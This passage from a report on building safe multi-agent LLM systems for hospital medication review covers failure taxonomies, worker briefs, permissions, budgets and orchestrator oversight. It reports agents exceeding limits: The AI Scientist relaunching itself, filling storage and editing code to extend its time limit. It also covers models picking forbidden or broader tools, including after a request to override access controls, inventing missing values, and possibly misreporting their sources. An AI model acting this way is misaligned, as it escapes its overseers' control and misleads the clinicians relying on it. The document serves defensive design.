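The percentages are shares of all the failures that the annotators or the judge labelled, and one run can contain several. They don't measure how often a system fails or how much harm each mode does. Withholding information accounts for less than 2% of the labels in either version, but an agent that withholds a creatinine value may kill a patient, while one that repeats a step wastes money.

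Several modes match the hospital's problems. A worker that guesses at a missing kidney value has failed to ask for clarification, and one that stops after eight drugs has ended too early. The colchicine error is harder to classify. "Withholding information" comes closest, because the orchestrator had the creatinine value and did not pass it on, but no agent's part of the trace looks wrong on its own. A judge that labels visible mistakes could easily miss this kind of failure, so the true share of overlooked dependencies may be higher than the table suggests.

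*MAESTRO* (2026) gave three further judge models the same final responses and reference answers, and the models disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. This is another reason for caution about the finer labels, and the three broad categories are probably safer to rely on than the 14 modes.

Some failure modes also depend on how a system stores its history. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps as modes that require a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. These three make up 20.7% of the labels in the conference version. The hospital's workers have separate contexts, but its orchestrator keeps one history for the whole case and can still repeat a step or lose a fact.

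Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. One, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with clearer role instructions, and to 40.6% with a workflow that let work go back for revision until a senior agent approved it. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks, so if each task ran once, the differences could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the gains were only one or two percentage points.

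The other system, built with a framework called AG2, solved mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a better prompt improved its accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while a new arrangement of agents made hardly any difference. Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures need deeper changes to the design. Even the repaired ChatDev failed on most of the tasks in the harder set. For the hospital, rewriting the briefs takes little work and is worth trying first, but these results give no reason to expect it to remove most failures.

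### Failures in discussion between agents

MAST covers whole systems, while *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens when agents exchange answers over several rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 failures that had more than one round of discussion.

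The taxonomy has six categories: reasoning and understanding of the task, communication, consensus and decisions, recovery and correction, coordination, and use of tools and evidence. Language models did most of the labelling. Three people described the errors in 200 failed discussions without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

Problems with recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed discussions and problems with consensus in 83.4%. Of 500 sampled successful discussions, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but recovery failures appeared in 94% of failed discussions and 37% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues infer that recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding them. This is partly true by definition, since a group that corrects its error usually reaches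 the right answer and so counts as successful.

The hospital's worker agents report to the orchestrator and don't debate, so the figures on consensus have little relevance to them. The finding on "persistent wrong framing", where a group keeps a mistaken view of the question until the end, is more relevant. It occurred in 60% of failed discussions but only 8% of successful ones. An orchestrator can impose a mistaken view on every worker at once through its briefs. If it describes the man's case as a routine check of doses, no worker will ask whether he should be taking colchicine at all.

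Pitre and colleagues also compared designs that differed in only one respect. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, access to retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not reduce it significantly. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, and adding a hierarchy made the groups change their answers less often without making them more accurate. Letting a worker look up a patient's creatinine level may therefore help much more than telling it that it is an experienced clinical pharmacist.

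### A puzzle divided among three agents

Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir isolated the problem of split constraints in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, using a logic puzzle with four houses, each with one resident, colour, pet and drink. One agent knew only rules that link two facts about the same house, for example that Alice lives in the red one. Another knew only rules about position, and a third knew only exclusions, such as David not living in the first house. An LLM planner chose which agent to ask and about what. It could see the remaining possibilities for each house but not the rules.

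The system solved the puzzle when its agents were language models, taking 48 rounds with rules in ordinary language and 40 with rules in a notation similar to the programming language Prolog. It got stuck when the agents were logic programs that could draw only valid conclusions from their own rules. That run stopped after 31 rounds because the planner kept asking similar questions, and only five of the rounds had made any progress.

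The language models solved the puzzle partly by going beyond their roles. With the ordinary-language rules, an agent ruled out a possibility that its own rules did not exclude in 4 of 36 checked steps. With the Prolog-like rules, this happened in 12 of 63. These guesses helped the system continue where the planner would otherwise have stalled.

Osama and colleagues attribute the deadlock to the planner. The puzzle supports this, since one can solve it in steps that each need only one agent's rules, the facts already in the shared table and the condition that no two houses share a value. However, the cause could also be how the logic programs applied that condition. The main comparison used a single run per setting on one puzzle, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often. An exploratory version with logic programs and extra checks on the planner's steps did reach the full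 solution.

Given the experiment's result, the hospital has reason to distrust even a correct final answer. An interactions worker without a creatinine value might guess from the man's age that his kidneys are weak and warn against colchicine. A test that scored only the recommendation would pass this correct warning. But the arrow would still be missing for the next patient, who might be 45, an age that wouldn't prompt the same guess. To find the missing arrow, testers have to check whether each conclusion follows from what was in the worker's brief.

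Giving one agent all the information doesn't guarantee a valid plan either. In an example from *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a single model with complete information had to divide the work in a kitchen. It calculated that three tasks would take one person 7 units of time against a limit of 6, marked the assignment as invalid and then chose it anyway. Agents with partial views rejected proposals that broke the limits they could see. This is one selected case, but it suggests that a worker with a narrow brief can help enforce a constraint if its brief includes that constraint.

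### Choosing the order of work

Once the hospital knows the dependencies, it can decide when each worker should run. *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* distinguishes sequential delegation, parallel assignment and hierarchical decomposition, in which part of the task is divided further.

Suppose extraction takes 20 seconds, dosing 30, interactions 40 and guidelines 25. The review takes 115 seconds if the workers run in sequence, or 20 + 40 = 60 seconds if the last three run in parallel after extraction. Sending the kidney function to the interactions worker doesn't add time, because the value comes from extraction, which has already finished. If the interactions worker also needs the proposed dose, it has to wait for the dosing worker, and the review takes 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 seconds. The extra 30 seconds is worth accepting because the dependency affects the patient's safety.

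When workers run in sequence, each one can use earlier results but is also more likely to trust them when it shouldn't. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

Hierarchical assignment suits tasks too large for one orchestrator to plan in detail. A second orchestrator could handle all the kidney questions, keeping closely connected work together, and direct its own dosing and interactions workers. But the main orchestrator would then have to brief the second one, which would brief the workers, and a fact could be lost at either step. The extra layer is hard to justify for one patient with nine drugs.

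*The Orchestrator Bottleneck* also tests an orchestrator that chooses among the three strategies by analysing the dependencies in each task. On document processing, compliance review and incident triage, it cost 28–42% less than a fixed sequence and lost at most 0.7 percentage points of task quality. On highly parallel tasks, a fixed parallel plan was still fastest because it spent no time choosing. The advantage of hierarchical planning began to disappear when coordination used more than about 15% of all tokens.

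These are business workflows, and the measure combines cost with delay. A loss of 0.7 percentage points would amount to one or two of the hospital's patients per day. Since every discharge review has nearly the same dependencies, the hospital can fix the order itself, putting dosing before interactions if the proposed dose matters to the interaction check. The orchestrator then cannot choose a faster order that ignores a dependency.

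### What a brief must contain

A good brief lets a worker do its part without guessing and states when it should stop. For the man with gout, who takes eight drugs, the brief for the worker checking drug interactions could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find combinations among his eight drugs that are unsafe for this patient, taking his kidney function into account |
| Inputs with sources | Each drug with its dose and place in the record; creatinine 95 on admission and 190 this morning, with links to the laboratory results |
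| Constraints | Clarithromycin continues for three days; he is allergic to penicillin |
| Permitted assumptions | The drug list is complete; assume nothing about kidney or liver function that the record does not state |
| Output format | One row for each of the 28 pairs, including pairs with no interaction, with the source and whether kidney function affects the result |
| Conditions for returning the task | A value is missing or contradictory, a drug is not in the database, or the answer depends on something the brief does not contain |

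The goal names the patient because "list the interactions between these drugs" would have led to the original error again. The output format also defines when the work is finished. Eight drugs form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so an ordinary program can detect an incomplete answer by counting the rows. Some dangers arise only from three drugs together, so the hospital would have to add any such combinations it wants the worker to check.

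Sources matter because a worker can't discover what a summary left out by rereading it. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) makes this point about plans based on reports from several agents. A reviewer who has only the reports can correct a calculation or notice that the plan overlooks something in them, but may need to go back to the source to find a resource the reports omitted. Similarly, if the extraction worker listed eight drugs and missed a ninth, the interactions worker could correctly check all 28 pairs of listed drugs without discovering the omission.

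The last part of the brief has to be explicit because models tend to fill gaps. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study called NoisyToolBench, in which models that lacked a required value often invented a plausible one instead of asking for it. If the creatinine is missing, a plausible invented value would be a normal one, which is also the most dangerous for this patient. The system must also make it easy to return a task. If the orchestrator treats every returned task as a failure and sends the same brief again, the worker has no way to get the missing value.

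Sending every worker the full record to solve the whole problem would give up the separate contexts that made the workers useful with large batches, and it would expose more of the patient's data. It could also make the workers less reliable. He and colleagues withhold the full plan and the conversation from their planner when it revises part of a plan, because irrelevant details can lead it to break the required format.

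A better compromise is to include the same short set of facts in every brief: age, weight, kidney and liver function, allergies and the full list of drugs. Ordinary code should copy these facts from the record so that the orchestrator cannot leave them out. The orchestrator can still write the goal and add details particular to the case. Pharmacists should choose the facts, and they can add more when testing reveals something else the work depends on.

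### Letting a person edit the plan

A pharmacist who saw the man's plan before it ran might notice that the interactions worker had no data on kidney function. AMBIPOM, a system built by He et al., lets people correct this kind of omission. It shows the plan as a graph, and each node displays its subtask, the agent responsible, the inputs and outputs, and the current status. The user can run one node at a time and inspect its result.

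The pharmacist could correct the plan by telling the planner that kidney function affects interactions. This is easy, but the planner would rewrite the entire plan and might change other parts, so she would have to reread all of it. She could also draw the missing arrow herself. The software applies such edits exactly as made, without involving a language model. AMBIPOM also lets users merge several nodes into one or split a node in two, by hand or with a model's help.

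Another option is to select part of the plan and ask the planner to rewrite only that part. This protects the rest from unwanted changes, but it could fail in the case the hospital cares about, because the planner receives only the selected nodes and their existing inputs and outputs. If the pharmacist selects the interactions node, whose only input is the drug list, and asks the planner to consider the kidneys, the planner may reword the subtask convincingly without adding creatinine as an input.

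The evidence from users is limited. Thirteen volunteers from an industrial research laboratory, all frequent users of language models, tried AMBIPOM and a simpler version. They combined written feedback with direct edits, and He and colleagues describe trade-offs between effort, control and risk. Both versions let users edit the plan, and the simpler one lacked only targeted rewriting and the merging and splitting of nodes, so the comparison can't show whether editing a plan is better than letting it run unedited. The study also did not test whether a clinician would notice a missing dependency.

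Reviewing 200 plans a day at one minute each would also take a pharmacist 3 hours and 20 minutes, and by the fiftieth nearly identical graph she would probably be looking less closely. It makes more sense for several pharmacists to edit one standard plan before the system goes into use, working through cases such as colchicine with clarithromycin. The software can then compare each day's plans with the standard one and show a pharmacist only those in which the orchestrator has removed an arrow, changed a worker or added a step. If the orchestrator never has a good reason to depart from the standard plan, the hospital can turn the plan into an ordinary workflow and stop using a language model to write it.

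## Limiting what each agent may do

A standard plan sets which worker runs when, but not what a worker does during its step. Suppose the guideline worker needs a passage on apixaban for patients with poor kidney function, and the library search returns an error. The worker might retry the search until someone stops it, search the open internet, read the patient's notes for clues or start another agent to help.

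"Autonomy" covers several freedoms of this kind, and the hospital can grant or withhold each one separately.

| Freedom | What can happen without a limit | Limit in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The scope widens: asked to check doses, the orchestrator starts to reconsider the diagnosis | A fixed list of tasks, which only staff can extend |
| Planning | The orchestrator keeps revising the plan and never finishes | A standard plan and a maximum number of revisions |
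| Choosing tools | A worker that only needs to read the record uses a tool that can also edit it | Each role sees only its own tools |
| Reading data | A worker opens other patients' records | A credential for one patient, which expires after the review |
| Acting on the world | An agent changes a prescription before anyone has checked the dose | Agents only propose changes, and a separate program makes them after approval |
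| Starting further agents | Agents start more agents, and the cost multiplies | Four workers, none of which can start another |
| Continuing without review | An early mistake passes into every later step | Stop conditions and compulsory approval |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools, from autonomy, the extent to which its developers designed it to work without a user's involvement. An agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools may have to ask before each step. The hospital can therefore let workers that only read and calculate run unattended, as long as their access is narrow and somebody still has to approve the result.

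### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

A model may ignore a limit written in its prompt, but a limit enforced by software holds regardless of what the model writes. Uppala (2026) measured the difference in *Prompts Don't Protect* with 200 requests designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one request, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The models saw 71 to 182 tools at a time. They had either no guidance, a prompt that named the permitted tools and prohibited all others, or a tool list from which a program had removed the forbidden tools. The table gives the share of requests in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

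| Model | No guidance | Limit in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the rates of 48–68% occurred despite explicit instructions, but in the results they are the rates for models given no guidance.

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The program also checks each call when it arrives, so a model that names a forbidden tool anyway still can't use it. The rates for the prompt are less certain. Uppala forced the models to choose a tool every time, which probably raised the rates. In a separate test that kept the limit in the prompt but let models decline, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. Newer models may also follow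 such prompts better. Even so, the hospital would have to measure the rate again whenever it changed the model, while the software limit would stay the same.

Removing tools does not make a model recognise that it can't do a task. In the same separate test, Llama still called a tool for 71% of the impossible requests after the program had removed the forbidden tools. A dosing worker that cannot change a prescription but has a messaging tool might message the ward and tell a nurse to change it. The hospital therefore has to consider how a worker could misuse each remaining tool.

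### Narrow tools and credentials

Security engineers use the term least privilege for giving a program no more access than its task needs. Listing the tools each role may use is only the first part of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the agent passes to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can delegate.

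The first level limits the dosing worker to a laboratory lookup and a dose calculator. The worker can use the lookup only while working on a brief, and only with the current patient's number. The lookup returns creatinine and weight but no psychiatric notes, and the worker cannot pass any authority on to another agent. Ordinary software issues the credential for each review, because an orchestrator that could write its own credentials could also expand the access they grant.

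A narrow credential catches mistakes as well as misuse. If the worker mistypes a patient number, the database rejects the request. If the worker had a hospital-wide account, the database would return another patient's creatinine, and the resulting dose might look normal.

A worker given a broad tool as a backup for a narrow one may use it before it needs to. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Calls to the narrow tools sometimes failed for temporary reasons such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

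Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool in more than 30% of cases. In the healthcare scenarios, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 at 3.1%. Models chose broad tools more often after failures. Across all domains, GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool only five times, but it switched to one 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two.

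Not every such choice is unreasonable, since a person might also try something different after two errors. But this tendency means worker agents would be most likely to use the broad tool during a database outage, when staff are already busy. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection after failures. Additional training worked better, but a hospital that buys its models may be unable to train them further. Removing the broad tool is simpler. If an agent sometimes needs a high-risk tool, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes showing it only when the current step requires it and the agent has authorisation.

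Permissions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for this problem at the design stage. Suppose the extraction worker can read notes but has no internet access, and the guideline worker can search the internet but not read notes. If the orchestrator copies a passage from the notes into the guideline worker's brief, that worker may enter the patient's details into a search engine. Uppala's program would not prevent this, because it does not cover tasks that pass to an agent with broader permissions. The hospital has to check what information can pass between each pair of agents, or restrict the guideline worker to a library inside the hospital.

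### Budgets and stop conditions

Reid and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, an agent from 2024 that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers had placed few restrictions on the code it ran. In one run it wrote code that relaunched the agent, and processes multiplied until a person intervened. In another it saved its progress so often that the files filled nearly a terabyte. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

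A time limit therefore has to be in software the agent cannot edit. A limit on steps alone is not enough, because later steps use more tokens as the history grows. The hospital also needs limits on tokens, time and storage.

Workers should share one budget. If B is the number of steps allowed for a patient and the orchestrator has used u of them, the shares of the n workers must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − u

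If a system is allowed 100 steps per patient and has used 12, four workers could split the remaining 88, with 22 each. If every new agent instead received a fresh budget, an agent could get around its limit by starting another. The number of agents can grow very fast when they may start others freely. If each one starts two more, the tenth generation alone has 1,024 agents.

Most tasks should end well before the budget runs out. The software can stop the interactions worker once it has returned a row for every pair of drugs. It should also stop any worker that repeats a failed call with the same arguments or lacks a value it needs. When it stops a worker for either of these reasons, or because the budget ran out, it must mark the result as incomplete. Otherwise the orchestrator may treat a list covering only 20 of 28 pairs as finished.

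### Mozi, a system for drug discovery

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these limits in a system for early drug discovery, which searches by computer for molecules that might treat a given disease. The orchestrator, called the supervisor, answers simple questions itself, gives a small task to one worker and writes a plan for anything complex. The plan has as few steps as possible, within a budget K. After each step, the supervisor decides whether it has enough information, should continue or needs to change the plan.

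Each worker has its own prompt and context. One does research and another runs computations. The software sorts tools into search, computation and file handling, according to the server that provides them. In strict mode, used in production, each worker sees only the category of tools for its role, so the research worker cannot start a computationally intensive docking simulation, which estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein. A permissive mode for debugging shows every worker all the tools. A hospital that copied this design would have to control who can switch modes, and test the system in strict mode.

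Long jobs follow fixed graphs, and programs check the format of the data between steps. At certain points the work pauses for a scientist, who can approve or reject a result, correct a parameter or return to an earlier state. In one run on Parkinson's disease, an expert used such a pause to override the software's prediction of where a molecule should bind.

The budget is less strict than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, which is only a sketch, K applies when the supervisor first writes the plan but does not appear in the line that revises it. A worker can also make many tool calls in one step. Cao and colleagues also mention budgets for computation tools but give no figures, and they admit that the computation agent tends to repeat a failed call and get stuck. If the steps run out before the supervisor has enough information, the pseudocode still combines the results, without marking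 the answer as incomplete.

They tested Mozi on 88 tasks against Biomni, an existing biomedical agent. When both used the model Qwen3-235B, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right and Biomni got 20. On the 26 multiple-choice questions, Mozi got 6 right and Biomni 4. With a smaller model, the classification scores were 25 for Mozi and 23 for Biomni. The systems differ in many ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tool filter. Three longer case studies produced candidate molecules, but only computer models assessed them. These tests fall well short of supporting the abstract's claim that Mozi can "completely mitigate error accumulation". The argument for the filter is that a worker cannot use a tool it doesn't have, which also explains the zeros in Uppala's results.

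### A certificate before every action

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates proposing an action from carrying it out in the control of data centres and the networks and power supplies they depend on. For example, moving a computing job to another site might overload the cooling there.

An operator might ask for lower carbon emissions from a computing cluster. A language model turns the request into precise objectives and can later explain what the system did, but it has no means of acting. Four software agents, which need not be language models, handle computing, power, cooling and network routes. Each proposes actions and lists the constraints those actions satisfy. A coordination layer then checks whether the proposals can be carried out together, since an action that helps computing may hinder cooling.

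If the agents' proposals can be combined, the system tests the combined action in a digital twin, a simulation updated with measurements from the real site. If the simulated action breaks no constraint, the twin issues a validation certificate. The software that controls the equipment refuses any action without one. When the simulation predicts a violation, the agents must look for another action. If the proposals can't be combined, the system changes nothing and shows the operator which constraints conflict.

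A certificate expires if conditions at the site change before the action takes place. The hospital could adopt this rule directly. On the morning of her discharge, the 82-year-old woman's creatinine is 160, and the validator accepts the reduced apixaban dose. A repeat test that afternoon shows 125, which is below the threshold of 133. Her age is then the only remaining reason for a lower dose, and age alone is not enough. If the pharmacist approved the morning's draft, the woman would go home with too little protection against a stroke. A certificate tied to the morning's result would expire when the new result arrived, and the software would repeat the review.

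The digital twin is harder for a hospital to copy. Engineers can simulate the temperature of a server room, but the hospital has no comparable simulation of whether this woman will bleed, so its certificate could show only that the dose follows the rules for the values in her record. Cruzes also relies on comparing predictions with measurements to notice when the twin has become inaccurate, but a hospital may learn of a bleed weeks later or never.

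The paper is a tutorial that proposes an architecture and does not report an experiment. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of network control, recommends the same separation, in which language models help write proposed changes and other software verifies, authorises and executes them. It is encouraging that two papers recommend the design, but their agreement does not show how many harmful changes it would stop in a hospital.

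### Permissions in the medication review

The hospital can now write down what each participant may do. "Shared facts" are facts, such as age, kidney function and the drug list, that ordinary code copies into every brief.

| Participant | Read | Calculate | Draft | Change a prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Shared facts and workers' results | No | The recommendation | No |
| Extraction worker | This patient's record | No | A list of facts with sources | No |
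| Dosing worker | Shared facts and this patient's laboratory results | Yes, with the dose calculator | Proposed doses | No |
| Interactions worker | Shared facts and the drug database | No | A list of interactions | No |
| Guideline worker | Shared facts without the name, and the guideline library | No | Relevant passages | No |
| Validator | This patient's record and all results | Yes, to check doses | Reasons for rejecting a result | No |
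| Pharmacist | Everything about this patient, including the trace | Yes | Can edit the recommendation | Yes, by approving it |
| Release program | The approved change and the latest laboratory results | No | No | Only the approved change, once |

The release program is ordinary code. Before it writes to the record, it checks that the pharmacist approved this exact change and that no newer result has made the certificate expire. An agent cannot get a prescription changed by claiming that the pharmacist agreed, because the program looks for her approval in the hospital's system, not in the agent's message.

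The validator can reject a dose but not correct it. If it replaced 5 mg with 2.5 mg, the new dose would reach the orchestrator unchecked. Because the orchestrator's access is narrow, it cannot look in the notes for an explanation when two results conflict. It has to send the question back to the extraction worker, which takes longer but keeps the full record out of the orchestrator's context.

### What tight limits cost

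Limits can make agents less successful at harmless tasks. On 140 harmless requests in Uppala's study, Qwen succeeded 60.7% of the time with the limit in the prompt and 48.6% with the forbidden tools removed. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% to 82.1%. The program never blocked a permitted call, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the models' tool lists. A hospital therefore has to retest its worker agents after it removes a tool, even one they should never have used.

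The delay from the software itself is negligible, at about 1.5 milliseconds per request for the tool list in Uppala's setup. Escalations take far more time. Suppose the hospital sets each worker's budget so that 99% of its tasks finish. With four workers whose failures are unrelated, the share of patients with at least one unfinished task is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

or about eight of the 200 patients a day. If each takes the pharmacist five minutes, she loses 40 minutes. A tighter budget that lets 95% of tasks finish would affect 18.5% of patients, or 37 a day, and take more than three hours. Larger budgets for computing could be much cheaper than her time.

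*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such controls by the attacks they prevent and also by the requests they wrongly refuse, the burden they place on users and the delay they add. The hospital can record every refusal and have a pharmacist and an engineer examine a sample each week. If the interactions worker keeps requesting a liver result it needs, they can add that result to its permissions without opening the rest of the record. Adding permissions one at a time is slow, but starting with broad access and removing permissions later would rely on staff noticing harm first.

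### Published levels of autonomy

Many organisations describe autonomy with a single number. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. Here are the levels for the medication review, with the pharmacist as the user.

| Level | User's role | In the medication review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She does the review and asks for help with single steps, such as a calculation |
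| 2 | Collaborator | She and the system share the work, and she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and asks for her advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The system works alone until it gets stuck or needs her to approve something |
| 5 | Observer | The system changes prescriptions itself, and she can only watch or switch it off |

The hospital's design is at level 4, which Feng and colleagues consider best for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and warn that users at level 4 may approve without looking. If they do, a level 4 agent can be about as dangerous as a level 5 agent. The hospital's choice is defensible only if the pharmacist has time to judge each draft, which can't be determined from the level alone.

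The scheme also doesn't fit this hospital perfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the ward doctor, not the pharmacist. A user can also be another agent, so the orchestrator is the dosing worker's user. A worker at level 4 might then get its approval from a language model instead of a person.

Different schemes use the same words and numbers for different things, so a supplier that advertises a "level 3" system has to say which scheme it is using. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an earlier set by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is level 2, "collaborator" is level 3, and both words describe the AI instead of the user. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) numbers its levels from 0 to 4. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*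 (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' version and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely operated undersea equipment.

Zhang and colleagues describe network systems along five dimensions instead of ranking them on a single scale. One dimension is whether an output is only advice, needs human approval or takes effect automatically within an authorised scope. The hospital can make that choice separately for each action. For example, it can let an agent read laboratory results automatically, require approval for dose changes, and treat a suggestion to stop a blood thinner only as advice for the doctor.

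Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Unlike Cruzes's certificates, which each cover a single action, these cover an agent. Each applies only to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, so the developer has to renew it when adding a tool. The proposal is untested, but the hospital could apply the same rule internally by requiring a new approval whenever someone adds an entry to the permission table.

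## What the orchestrator can supervise

The hospital's software prevents every agent, including the orchestrator, from changing a prescription. The orchestrator runs the review, but its control over the workers depends on whether it can notice their mistakes and what it can do about them.

### Six powers and their limits

An orchestrator can select a worker, brief it, question it, reject its result, replace it or end its work.

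| Power | In the medication review | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Gives a question about kidney function to the dosing worker | It chooses from short descriptions of the workers |
| Brief | States the goal and lists the drugs | The worker may have no other source for a fact the brief omits |
| Question | Asks the interactions worker whether it checked ibuprofen | The answer is another report from the same worker |
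| Reject | Returns a result that covers eight of nine drugs | The fault has to be visible in the report |
| Replace | Gives the task to a new copy of the worker | A copy that runs on the same model may repeat the error |
| End | Stops a worker that keeps searching | It has to know that the worker is still searching |

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit that runs Claude models as agents, shows how these powers work in practice. A developer gives each worker its own instructions, tools, model and maximum number of turns. The orchestrator sends a worker only the text of the brief, unless it copies over its whole conversation, and gets back only the worker's final message. If a worker reaches its turn limit, the software marks the output as partial. The firmest controls, the tool list and the turn limit, therefore belong to the developer rather than the orchestrator.

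The orchestrator may also be unable to intervene while a worker is running. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends several workers to search the web in parallel. The lead agent had to wait for each group of workers to finish and could not steer them while they ran. A worker that misread its brief would complete the wrong job before the lead agent could reject it, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. In the toolkit, workers run in the background by default, so the orchestrator can do other things while it waits, but it still doesn't see their intermediate steps.

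### What the reports leave out

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is going home with a new antibiotic. The guideline worker searches for the current guideline twice without success, so it opens an archived edition from 2017 and reports an outdated dose "according to the hospital guideline", with a page number. The trace contains both failed searches and the date of the edition, but the orchestrator reads only the report, which gives no sign of the problem.

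Anthropic's developers had a similar problem with their early agents, which consistently chose content farms, websites that publish large amounts of text to attract search traffic, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this, and the developers added guidance on source quality to the prompts. Users also complained that the agents missed obvious information. The developers could not tell whether the search terms, the sources or the tools were at fault until they recorded full traces. An orchestrator that reads only final reports has less information than those developers had.

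Errors can also get through when they are plainly visible. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent typically accepts flawed input as valid and works from it, where a human colleague might question it. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. Someone in a purchasing department would probably ask about a tenfold jump in demand. An orchestrator could detect the jump too, but only if it had an earlier figure and compared the two.

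Questioning the worker is a weak remedy. If the orchestrator asks the guideline worker whether it used the current edition, the worker may answer yes even if it didn't. The brief could require the date of every source, which would expose this error, but the hospital would have to think of each such requirement beforehand.

### The price of reading more

Suppose each of the four workers produces a trace of 8,000 tokens, of which the last 300 are its report. The orchestrator then reads

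(4 × 300) / (4 × 8,000) = 3.75%

of the record. These proportions are realistic. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an online summary of the company's engineering posts, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

The orchestrator could also read a list of each worker's tool calls, compiled by ordinary software. The second row of this table includes that list, at an assumed 400 tokens per worker.

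| What the orchestrator reads | Tokens per patient | Tokens per day | Share of the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reports | 1,200 | 240,000 | 3.75% |
| Four reports and four lists of tool calls | 2,800 | 560,000 | 8.75% |
| One full trace and three reports | 8,900 | 1.78 million | 27.8% |
| Four full traces | 32,000 | 6.4 million | 100% |

The orchestrator rereads its history at every turn, so these figures grow. If it took ten turns after receiving four full traces, it would process 64 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that would cost $192 a day, compared with about $7 for the reports alone, a difference a hospital could afford.

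The greater drawback is probably lower accuracy, because an orchestrator that reads every trace loses the benefit of separate contexts. Anthropic considers the short reports a strength because they let the lead agent draw on more material than one context can hold. In the company's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading several Claude Sonnet 4 workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Reading the traces would also give the orchestrator passages from the patient's notes, which the hospital deliberately does not permit it to see.

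The list of tool calls is a good compromise because software writes it, so a worker cannot leave anything out. For the woman with the antibiotic, it would contain two failed searches and an archived document, and the orchestrator could then ask for that one trace. If the orchestrator opened a trace at random, it would find the right one only a quarter of the time. But the list wouldn't help if the worker opened the right guideline and misread it.

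### One mistake reaches every worker

An orchestrator's error can affect the whole review, not just one part of it as a worker's error does. Reid and colleagues point out that an orchestrator's weaknesses in dividing tasks or choosing specialists carry over to every agent below it.

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. It also wrote vague briefs. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Each had done roughly what the brief asked. The developers then gave the lead agent more detailed instructions for delegating, including how many workers to use for different kinds of question.

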